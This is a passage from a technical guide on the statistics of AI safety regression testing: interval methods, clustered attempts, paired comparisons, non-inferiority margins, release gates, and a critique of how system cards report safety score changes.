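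$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The middle of this interval, 20.6%, is the rate the developer would get by adding about 1.9 failures and 1.9 passes to the real ones. In a run of 500 attempts, the same addition would barely change the rate.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each possible count instead of the bell curve. For three failures in a run of 20, it goes from 3.2% to 37.9%. The lower limit is the true fail rate at which a run of 20 would have three or more failures 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have three or fewer 2.5% of the time.

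All three methods assume independent attempts, but they differ in how often their 95% intervals contain the true fail rate. For the normal interval, this frequency approaches 95% only as the number of attempts grows. The Wilson interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but somewhat less often for certain true rates. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains it at least 95% of the time whatever the true rate is, and usually more often, so it is wider than necessary.

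### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each possible fail rate was before the run, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior, the uniform, treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After f failures and s passes, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + f and 1 + s. In effect, the prior adds one failure and one pass to the count. After three failures and 17 passes, the middle 95% of the distribution spans 5.4% to 36.3%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

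The two intervals mean different things, though. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in the Bayesian interval. The 95% in a confidence interval means only that, over many runs, about 95% of the intervals the method produces would contain the true rate. People often misread it as the probability that the true rate lies in the one interval they have.

A uniform prior is safer for testing a new version because the run itself determines nearly all of the result. It is still a strange description of a model trained to refuse, since it gives a 50% chance to fail rates above one half. Using the baseline's results as the prior would be a mistake, even though it would give a narrower interval. With the baseline's 20 failures in 500 as the prior, the candidate's estimated fail rate would be about 5% instead of 6%, and half of the apparent regression would disappear before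 anyone had examined it.

The table shows each method's interval for both results from the garak run, including the keyword list's zero matches in the same 20 outputs. The last column shows how often each method's interval would contain a true rate of 1%, calculated for runs of 100 independent attempts.

| Method | 3 failures in 20 | 0 failures in 20 | Contains a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
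| Normal | −0.6% to 30.6% | 0% to 0% | 63% of runs |
| Wilson | 5.2% to 36.0% | 0% to 16.1% | 92% of runs |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.2% to 37.9% | 0% to 16.8% | 98% of runs |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 5.4% to 36.3% | 0.1% to 16.1% | 92% of runs |

The normal interval does badly at a true fail rate of 1% because 37% of such runs have no failures, which makes both ends of the interval zero. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals miss the true rate when a run has three or more failures, because the whole interval is then above 1%. That error makes the model look worse than it is, which is less dangerous in a safety test than making it look better.

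### Testing the methods on small samples

In a simulation, researchers choose the true rate themselves, so they can check which intervals contain it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) did this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the normal interval). They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 runs at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, or 80,000 runs in all. They then repeated the experiment five times with new random numbers.

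Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall looks small because most of the simulated rates were far from zero. Release tests often involve rates of a few per cent or less, where the normal interval is least accurate. The table shows its coverage falling to 63% with the same number of attempts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice.

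They accept that the normal interval works with thousands of independent results, but point out that large benchmarks often consist of small parts that each need their own interval. The same is true of a regression suite. If the developer's 100 prompts are split equally among ten probes, each probe's fail rate comes from only 50 attempts on ten prompts.

Arawjo reached a similar conclusion about single rates. The paper's free Python package, evalstats, chooses a statistical method automatically and uses the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail rate. Arawjo tested the candidate methods on artificial data and random samples of real benchmark results, and compared their average and worst coverage.

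The two papers differ on how small a sample can be. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well even with only three questions. evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cut-off that Arawjo describes as only loosely informed by simulations. For a single fail rate, a very wide interval seems more useful than none. For example, ten clean attempts have a Wilson interval of 0% to 28%, which shows clearly that the test was too short.

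Bowyer and colleagues also disagree with Arawjo about how to compare two models on the same questions. They recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that Bonett and Price's interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms, and that the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 questions. This disagreement doesn't affect the interval for one version.

### When nothing fails

Suppose a probe sends 30 independent attempts and none of them fails. The developer now needs only an upper limit, because the lower one is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of 30 passes in a row is (1−r)³⁰, and this equals 5% when r is 9.5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean run even less often, so 9.5% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. For n clean attempts, the limit is

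$$r_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It gives 10% for 30 attempts, which is close enough for planning. The limit is lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval (11.6% by Clopper–Pearson) because a two-sided interval allows only half of its 5% error at the upper end.

For the 20 clean outputs in the garak run, the upper limit on the fail rate is 13.9%. The passing result is therefore compatible with a true fail rate almost as high as the 15% that failed.

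The table shows how many independent attempts the developer needs to put the upper limit at or below a given rate.

| Upper limit on the fail rate | Attempts needed with no failures | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The developer has to choose the number of attempts before the run. Suppose the developer instead plans to send 299 attempts and accept the model if none fail, but if exactly one fails, to continue to 473 and accept the model if there are no more failures. A model with a true fail rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it can pass at either point.

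All of these limits also assume that the attempts resemble the use the developer wants to draw conclusions about, because even a narrow interval accounts only for chance in sampling. If the developer draws 299 requests at random from last month's customer messages and none fails, the limit of 1% applies to customers who behave like last month's. A clean run of a regression suite puts no such limit on failures in ordinary use, or on the success of an attacker who keeps rewording a request.

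### Resampling the run

garak calculates its intervals with the bootstrap, which uses the observed results as a stand-in for all the results that the target could produce. For the run with three failures in 20, the software would draw 20 results at random from the original 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It would calculate the fail rate of this new set and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these rates forms the interval, which for three failures in 20 runs from 0% to 30%.

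By default, garak draws 10,000 new sets and gives an interval only if the sample size is at least 30, so today it would print none for a run of 20. Users can change the minimum, but according to the documentation, lowering it significantly compromises the statistics. The console prints both ends of the interval instead of a single "plus or minus" figure because the resampled rates may be lopsided.

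Thirty is probably too low a minimum for a safety test. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals, like normal intervals, contained the true rate too rarely. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every setting and strongly advises against using them for fewer than 100 items. For a related task, computing bootstrap intervals for a detector's F1 score, garak itself requires at least 50 samples, according to its page on detector quality.

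The bootstrap can't give a useful interval when a run has no failures. Every set drawn from 30 passes contains only passes, so all 10,000 fail rates are zero and the interval is 0% to 0%. Yet a model with a true fail rate of 5% gets through 30 independent attempts without a failure 21% of the time. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, advises users of its bootstrap function to consider another method if all the observations are identical.

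To get an interval with any width, the developer has to add something that the run didn't contain. The uniform prior adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass, which gives a one-sided upper limit of 9.2% for 30 clean attempts, close to the exact 9.5%. Using the exact limit whenever there are no failures is simpler, and the developer can make that a rule before the run.

### Five attempts on one prompt

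The baseline's 500 attempts are not independent. If one attempt on a prompt has failed, another attempt on the same prompt fails 40% of the time, compared with 4% for the suite as a whole. Five attempts on one prompt therefore give less information about the model's general fail rate than one attempt on each of five prompts. Statisticians call a group of related results, such as the attempts on one prompt, a cluster.

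Treating all 500 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.88 points. To allow for the clusters, the developer can calculate a fail rate for each prompt and treat it as one observation. Four prompts have a rate of 40%, four have 60%, and 92 have 0%. The standard deviation of these 100 rates is 13.9 points, and dividing it by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 1.39 points. About 198 independent attempts with the same fail rate would give the same standard error, so the effective sample size of the developer's 500 attempts is 198.

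If prompts have different numbers of attempts, the developer can use a more general formula, which Bowyer and colleagues take from earlier work by Evan Miller. Here N is the total number of attempts, ȳ is the overall fail rate, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, with i and j standing for two different attempts on prompt t:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_t\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(y_{i,t}-\bar y)(y_{j,t}-\bar y)}$$

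Each pair of attempts on the same prompt adds a positive amount to the sum if their results match and a negative amount if they differ. If results on the same prompt match no more often than expected by chance, the sum is close to zero and the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

The right standard error depends on what the developer wants to know. If the 100 prompts stand for a larger set of similar prompts that the developer could have written, it is 1.39 points, and the usual 0.88 is too small. If the developer only wants to know how the same 100 prompts would score in another run, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. The usual 0.88 is then too large, and the standard error is about 0.69 points because only the eight weak prompts seem to vary between runs.

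For the larger set of prompts, a common shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. With 500 attempts, the interval for the baseline would be 2.6% to 6.1%. With 198, it is 2.0% to 7.7%. (Neither interval allows for the judge's mistakes, which need the separate correction.)

The wider interval is better but still approximate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals based on the clustered standard error contained the true rate too rarely when samples were small. evalstats includes a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves validating it to future work.

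Bowyer and colleagues compared methods on clustered data, and only a Bayesian model with clusters built into it had the right coverage at every sample size. The model gives each prompt its own fail rate and uses two quantities to describe these rates, the overall rate and how widely the prompts' rates scatter around it. The software draws thousands of random pairs of values for these quantities, weights each pair by how well it explains the number of failures on every prompt, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted overall rates as the interval. The calculation needs only a short program and takes negligible computation compared with running the test.

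Counting prompts instead of attempts avoids the problem. Eight of the baseline's 100 prompts failed at least once in five attempts, and each prompt contributes one result to that count. If the prompts are independent, the ordinary Wilson interval applies and runs from 4.1% to 15.0%.

Clustering is hardest to account for after a clean run, because without failures the developer can't measure how strongly they cluster. Suppose the developer sends 60 prompts five times each and all 300 attempts pass. If the attempts are independent, the upper limit on the fail rate is 1%. If every prompt either always fails or always passes, the run amounts to 60 independent tests, and the limit is 4.9%. If failures cluster as strongly as in the baseline's run, the limit is about 2.5%. To claim that the rate is below 1%, the developer therefore needs either 299 separate prompts or good evidence from other runs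 that failures hardly cluster.

garak sends each prompt five times by default, so six prompts would be enough to reach its minimum of 30 if the minimum counts responses. Anyone who relies on its intervals should check whether the software resamples single responses or whole prompts. On the baseline, resampling single responses would give an interval of about 2.4% to 5.8%, while resampling prompts, with all five attempts kept together, would give roughly 1.5% to 7%.

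### More prompts or more repeats

With N prompts and K attempts on each, the standard error has two sources:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(B+\frac{W}{K}\right)}$$

B is the variance of the true fail rate across prompts, and W is the average variance between attempts on the same prompt. Extra attempts per prompt reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. In the baseline's run, B is about 0.0146 and W is 0.024. The table shows the standard error the developer could expect from other designs if any new prompts were similar to the old ones.

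| Prompts | Attempts on each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.39 points |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 1.03 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.88 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1.23 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.44 points |

Sending the same 100 prompts 50 times each would take ten times as many attempts but barely narrow the interval. No number of repeats could bring the standard error below 1.21 points, because the developer would still have only 100 prompts.

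Abbas and colleagues use a rule from Miller to choose K, the number of attempts per prompt. They run a pilot of 100 randomly chosen prompts with ten attempts on each, then calculate the average variance within a prompt and the variance between the prompts' average scores. They choose K so that the within-prompt variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-prompt variance. On the baseline, five attempts bring the first figure down to 0.0048, about a quarter of the between-prompt variance of 0.0194. Whether a quarter counts as "much smaller" is a matter of judgement, but doubling the attempts to ten would reduce the standard error only from 1.39 to 1.30 points, while doubling the prompts would reduce it to 0.98.

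The rule shows when repeats have stopped helping, but a suite of 20 prompts can satisfy it and still have a very wide interval.

Repeats are more useful when the prompts have similar fail rates. If every prompt had the same 4% chance of failing, B would be zero, and a second attempt on an old prompt would be as useful as a first attempt on a new one. Repeats also help when the developer only wants the fail rate of a fixed suite. Going from five attempts per prompt to 50 would cut the standard error of that rate from 0.69 to 0.22 points. The developer also can't estimate W, which the formula uses, from only one attempt per prompt. Two attempts on each of 250 prompts would be a reasonable compromise if somebody has the time to write and check 150 more prompts.

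The new prompts also have to be different enough to count as new. Ten rewordings of one past failure will probably pass or fail together, just as repeated attempts do. Bowyer and colleagues give a similar example from reading tests, where a hard passage lowers the score on every question about it. The developer should give the rewordings a shared label in the log and treat them as one cluster when calculating the standard error.

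## Comparing a new version with the old one

Eight of the 100 prompts failed at least once on the baseline, and 17 did on the candidate. To compare the versions, the developer needs an interval for the difference between these two rates. The separate Wilson intervals, 4.1% to 15.0% and 10.9% to 25.5%, overlap, but that isn't enough to conclude that the versions may be equally safe. Each interval allows for the chance that these 100 prompts are unusually easy or hard, but both versions answered the same prompts.

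### The same prompts for both versions

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question instead of comparing their averages. The table compares the two versions in the example prompt by prompt, counting a prompt as a failure if at least one of its five attempts failed.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
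| Baseline passes | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| Baseline fails | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Five prompts fail on both versions. If the versions failed independently, only one or two would. Some prompts are harder than others, and Bowyer and colleagues explain that this shared difficulty cancels out when both models answer the same questions. The standard error of the 9-point difference is 3.8 points with the same prompts, but it would be 4.6 if each version had its own set. The developer would then need about 151 prompts per version to bring it back down to 3.8. Pairing would increase the standard error only if prompts that failed on one version were less likely to fail on the other, which is unlikely when one version is an update of the other.

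### The exact McNemar test

The 85 prompts with the same result on both versions can't show which version is worse, so the McNemar test uses only the 15 on which they disagree. If neither version were more likely to fail, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the candidate would be the one that fails about half the time. In the example it fails on 12 of the 15. The test adds up the chances of 12, 13, 14 and 15 heads in 15 tosses, then doubles the sum because an equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising:

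$$p = 2\times\frac{455+105+15+1}{2^{15}} = 2\times\frac{576}{32{,}768}\approx 0.035$$

A split at least this uneven would therefore occur 3.5% of the time if the versions were equally likely to fail. By convention, a result below 5% is statistically significant. The exact test is too cautious with small numbers, so for samples of 15 to 100 items Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 2.1% here.

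Even if the result is significant, some of the 12 prompts may not have got worse. A prompt that fails 10% of the time on both versions has a 41% chance of at least one failure in five attempts, so the two versions' results will differ on it in almost half of all comparisons. These differences are equally likely in both directions, so the test uses how they split rather than how many there are. The developer can check this by running the baseline twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test like this, comparing two samples from the same model.

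The p-value doesn't show how large the difference is. With b prompts that fail only on the candidate, c that fail only on the baseline and N prompts in all, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{N}\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/N}}{N}$$

For the example, this gives a difference of 9 points with an interval of 1.6 to 16.4. The Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo prefers for small samples, adds one imaginary prompt to each kind of disagreement and runs from 1.1 to 16.6. With either interval, the candidate's true increase in weak prompts could be as small as one or two per hundred or nearly twice the increase found in the run.

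A confidence interval and a significance test can also disagree when a result is close to the threshold. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports both for a comparison of 8-billion-parameter models. The bootstrap interval lay just above zero, which indicates a significant difference, but the exact McNemar test gave p = 0.0535, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A developer who will act on the outcome should choose one method before the run.

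### Thirty failures against twenty

Comparing attempts instead of prompts gives a different answer. If the developer treats all 1,000 attempts as independent, 30 failures in 500 against 20 in 500 give a p-value of about 0.15. The difference is 2 percentage points, with an interval of −0.7 to 4.7.

This calculation ignores the clustering of attempts, which makes the interval too narrow, and the pairing of prompts, which makes it too wide. A better method is to subtract each prompt's fail rate on the baseline from its fail rate on the candidate, then calculate the standard error of the mean of the 100 differences. If the 12 newly weak prompts account for 18 of the candidate's 30 failures, this standard error is about 1.4 points, almost the same as in the crude calculation. The two mistakes roughly cancel out here, but they won't in every run.

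Both p-values can therefore be right, because they test different things. The candidate fails on more prompts, but less often on each of them. There is fairly good evidence (p = 0.035) that more of the suite's prompts can now produce an unsafe response, but much weaker evidence (p = 0.15) that a single response is more likely to be unsafe. Which of these matters more depends on the kind of harm. The developer should name the main measure before the run, so that nobody can later pick the p-value that supports the release decision they want.

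### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no worse"

The interval reaches 4.7 points, so the data are compatible with the candidate having a true fail rate more than twice the baseline's. The p-value of 0.15 therefore doesn't show that the candidate is no worse than the baseline. A non-significant result can mean that the versions are alike or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

Very small tests can't detect a regression. If only five prompts give different results on the two versions, and all five fail on the candidate, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.063. With fewer than six such prompts, no result is significant at the 0.05 level. A developer who releases any candidate without a significant decline could therefore pass every candidate by using ten prompts that rarely fail.

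Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how much the choice of release rule matters in an example where an update lowers a score by 20 points, the developer would tolerate a drop of 5, and the standard error is 10 points. The update passes 56% of the time if the developer releases it unless the test detects excessive harm, but less than 0.1% of the time if the test must show that the harm is within the tolerance.

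Statisticians call the stricter rule a non-inferiority test. The developer starts by assuming that the candidate is unacceptably worse than the old version, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes, and has to find evidence that it isn't. In an ordinary test, the starting assumption is that the versions are equal. To run a non-inferiority test, the developer chooses a margin, which is the largest worsening the release rule allows, and requires the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie below it.

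The candidate in the example passes with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3, because its interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7. A developer who chose the margin after seeing this interval could get either result, so developers have to choose the margin before they see the results. A candidate can also pass despite a statistically significant decline. If a very large suite gave an interval of 0.4 to 1.6 points, the decline would be real but well within a margin of 3.

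*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends basing the margin on the smallest difference that matters in practice or on a tolerance already stated, and choosing a smaller margin for users for whom a wrong action has serious consequences. The paper's own margin of 2 points is conveniently also the smallest difference its paired comparisons can detect. A safety team should instead set the margin by the harm it can accept, then collect enough prompts to test it. Even a 3-point margin would allow a baseline fail rate of 4% to rise to almost 7%.

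The exact margin can matter. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed coding models with a margin of 3 points, or about 16 of 542 tasks, and reports that its verdicts would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. This narrow range suggests that a margin slightly outside it would have changed at least one verdict.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

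The power of a test is the chance that it finds a difference of a given size. Suppose that 12% of all similar prompts would fail only on the candidate and 3% only on the baseline, as in the example. A new run of 100 prompts would give a significant result only about 58% of the time, so the developer could easily have missed the regression. Reaching the usual target of 80% power would take about 155 prompts.

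Detecting the difference in fail rates is harder. If the true rates are 4% and 6%, the developer needs about 1,860 independent attempts per version for 80% power, almost four times as many as in the example. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate the required number of attempts before a run. It can also account for the effect of each test item's difficulty on both models, which the ordinary formula for two separate samples leaves out.

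Showing that a candidate is no worse than the old version can take even more data. The table is for two versions that are in fact equally safe but disagree on 10% of prompts, with each version failing on half of those.

| Margin | Prompts needed for 80% power | Chance of passing with 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 80 | 89% |
| 5 points | About 310 | 35% |
| 3 points | About 870 | 16% |

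With 100 prompts and a margin of 5 points, the developer would therefore hold back an equally safe candidate about two times in three. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they tried their procedure on small classifiers of handwritten digits. They had too little data to certify anything, so the procedure kept the old model in every run, including one series in which the update had improved average accuracy.

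### Testing several categories

Regression suites usually cover several kinds of harm, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the developer runs eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

Holm's correction brings this chance back to 5% or less. The developer sorts the eight p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/8, or 0.00625. If it is below that, the developer compares the next one with 0.05/7, and so on until one fails. *evalci* applies the correction to every comparison the user ran, so users can't correct for only the ones they chose to report. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results and therefore flags more.

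Correcting for multiple comparisons means missing more regressions. With 15 disagreements in a category, a split of 12 to 3 is significant at the 5% level, but the corrected threshold of 0.00625 requires 14 to 1. If the candidate truly fails in 80% of disagreements, the correction lowers the chance of detecting this from 65% to 17%. Arawjo considers simple corrections too conservative when the comparisons share items and recommends methods that account for the overlap. These methods help most when the developer compares several versions on the same prompts, and less when each category has its own prompts.

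For a safety suite, it seems sensible to report both the corrected and uncorrected results and to read the responses behind every flag in the uncorrected results. This takes a few hours of reading for each false alarm, but it can catch regressions that would otherwise reach users.

Zhang and colleagues show that non-inferiority tests need no correction if a candidate has to pass in every category. A candidate that is unacceptably worse on hate speech still has to pass the hate speech test, and the other seven tests can't make that easier. In their simulations, a candidate was 2.2 points worse in one category, just beyond a tolerance of 2. When release required proof of non-inferiority in every category, the candidate was released in 2.9% of trials with one category and 2.6% with 32. When it was released unless a corrected test detected harm, it got through in 92.7% of trials with one category,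 rising to 99.7% with 32 because the correction made harm harder to detect. The comparison shows that a correction can weaken a safety check, although most of these releases would have done little damage because the candidate was only slightly over the limit.

The strict rule can also reject safe candidates. If each of eight independent tests has 80% power, a safe candidate passes all eight only 17% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, each test needs about 97% power.

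Testing many candidates also raises the chance that a harmful one passes. In a further simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested up to 100 harmful candidates on the same data and released any that passed. With 100 candidates and no correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error rate among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A team that keeps adjusting a model and retesting it on the same suite has a similar problem, even if it doesn't record how many versions it tried.

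### GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant, the model then in production, on deliberately difficult conversations that represent challenging examples from real use. The score is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's policy. An asterisk marks a significant change according to an exact paired McNemar test.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points | Significant |
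|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 | No |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 | No |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 | No |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 | No |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 | No |

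Six of the eight scores fell, but OpenAI calls the model "comparable" to its predecessor, by which it means not significantly different, in every category except gore and sexual content. The scores for hate and extremism fell by more than the score for sexual content, so readers need to know how many prompts each category contained, which OpenAI doesn't report.

On the extremism test, GPT-5.3 Instant had no failures, so every failure by GPT-5.5 Instant counts as a disagreement between the two models, and six would have been significant at an uncorrected 5% threshold. If OpenAI used that threshold and scored one response per prompt, the published scores, including 0.981 for GPT-5.2 Instant, fit only a set of 53 prompts. GPT-5.5 Instant would then have failed three times, which gives p = 0.25 and a Bonett–Price interval from about 2 points better to 13 points worse. With 53 prompts, the test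 couldn't have flagged a decline until the score fell below 0.89. These results rest on a sample size inferred from rounded figures, because OpenAI didn't publish the actual one.

OpenAI doesn't mention correcting for testing eight categories. Eight independent tests would produce two or more false alarms only about 6% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain both flags. New scores for both models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, also support the flags, with gore falling from 0.812 to 0.604 and sexual content from 0.888 to 0.836. Both models score 1.000 on hate, so the earlier decline no longer appears. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change between cards, so the new hate scores don't prove that the old decline was due to chance.

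OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant with a system-level safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, and with further restrictions on sexual content and gore for users it believed to be under 18. The card describes no additional measure against gore for adults. OpenAI ran the tests without system-level safeguards, so the scores measure how the model itself changed but not how much of the decline remained in the product.

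In the same card, OpenAI reports no meaningful difference on a test of gender bias because the models' confidence intervals overlap. Overlap is weak evidence of no difference, since the intervals for the 8 and 17 weak prompts in the example also overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes minor declines on erotic images as having "low statistical significance", which readers could easily take to mean that the declines are unimportant.

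The test itself can also cause a large drop in a score. OpenAI traced a drop in the larger GPT-5.5 model's hate score, from 0.943 to 0.868, to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policy permits such translations, but the McNemar test would count them as real failures. Reading the responses where the two versions' results differ is therefore a useful check, and there are usually few of them.

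### Small declines over several versions

OpenAI ran its test against GPT-5.3 Instant only, but the May card also gives scores for two earlier models. On sexual content involving minors, the four models scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810, from oldest to newest. The successive declines of 1.6, 6.3 and 3.5 points add up to 11.4 points, which raised the share of unsafe responses on these difficult prompts from 7.6% to 19.0%. Without sample sizes, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the total decline is significant, and a test against only the previous model can't show this either.

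If each release is allowed to score up to 2 points worse than the last, a model can become 10 points worse over five releases while passing every test. Researchers who study updates to medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep". *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the errors of successive tests accumulate, so a developer who makes enough updates will eventually approve some that should have failed. In the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that didn't control the error rate. Two policies that did control it limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates.

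The simplest protection is to compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one. The developer has to rerun the older version too, instead of relying on its old score. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.957 on sexual content involving minors when OpenAI released it, but 0.924 in the May 2026 card. That gap of 3.3 points is almost as large as the decline from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. The scores for graphic violence changed even more. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), from March, GPT-5.3 Instant has the lowest score of three models, at 0.781, but in the May card it has the highest of the three, at 0.867, in what appears to be the same category under the name "gore".

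The August card shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. By then OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice. The table gives both cards' scores for sexual content involving minors.

| Model | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.924 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.908 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.810 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 0.991 |
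| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.922 |

The May update more than reversed the earlier decline. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol against the June update, found a difference of 1.7 points and called the two comparable in this category. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the May update is 6.9 points.

The May update's 0.991 may be partly luck, though, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. A developer who uses the best past result as the reference will see declines that aren't real, while using a weak version will hide some real declines. It is safer to choose the reference version in advance, keep it available to run, and replace it only when a newer version has proved at least as safe in every category.

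## Setting the release gate

The candidate's fail rate in the example is 9 percentage points higher than the baseline's, with an interval of 1.6 to 16.4 points. The developer should have written a rule before the run for deciding whether such a difference stops the release. The rule has to cover which prompts to send and when, what results count as a pass, and who can release the model if it doesn't pass.

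### Past failures, fresh prompts and harmless requests

The first set consists of past failures. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends keeping this set small and unchanged from one version to the next. If the developer adds harder prompts between two runs, the fail rate can rise even though the model hasn't changed. The developer should therefore hold new prompts until the next planned revision of the suite, when it can run the baseline on them too.

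A frozen suite becomes easier over time because engineers fix the failures it contains, and a fix may work only for the suite's exact wording. In *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed systems, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) recommend testing every update on both a persistent regression set and a fresh set. If the candidate fails 2% of the old fraud prompts but 20% of newly written ones, the fix was probably too narrow. Fresh prompts can come from shadow mode, in which a new version handles real requests but its actions have no outside effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends shadow-mode records as a source of realistic regression tests.

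A model that refuses everything has a fail rate of 0% on every probe. To catch this, the suite needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to shoot a portrait at night or kill the weeds in a driveway. A refusal of one of these requests counts as a failure. The developer should compare the two versions' refusal rates on these requests in the same way as their fail rates, but set a separate limit for them, because a combined rate would let a model offset unsafe answers by refusing fewer harmless requests.

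### When each set runs

Running every prompt after every small edit would be slow and expensive. The table shows a schedule that would suit the example.

| Occasion | What the developer runs | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|
| Every change to the system prompt, filters or code | 20 past failures, one attempt each | Whether to investigate before continuing |
| Every night | All past failures and harmless requests | Whether something has drifted |
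| Release candidate | All three sets, on candidate and baseline | Whether to release |
| Update by an outside provider | The same as for a release candidate | Whether to adopt the update |

The quick run catches only large breakages. If a change raises the fail rate on those 20 prompts to 50%, at least one failure is practically certain, but if it raises the rate to 2%, the run will be clean about two times in three. A nightly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 nights, so an alarm should lead to an investigation and not an automatic block.

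Zhou would rerun the frozen suite whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the documents the system searches change. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on systems of several AI agents, also requires a new test after any change to the model, prompt or operating rules. It adds that a new deployment can reuse the procedure but not the old numbers.

The cost of these runs varies widely. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for regression testing of AI agents, estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 per run. But the paper's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each. A developer should measure the time and cost of a small pilot before setting the schedule.

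### Absolute limits, margins and zero tolerance

An absolute limit caps the fail rate regardless of the baseline's result. A gate needs this limit because small increases in the fail rate can pass the margin at every release and add up over time. It still needs the margin, since a model whose fail rate rose from 1% to 4.9% would pass an absolute limit of 5%.

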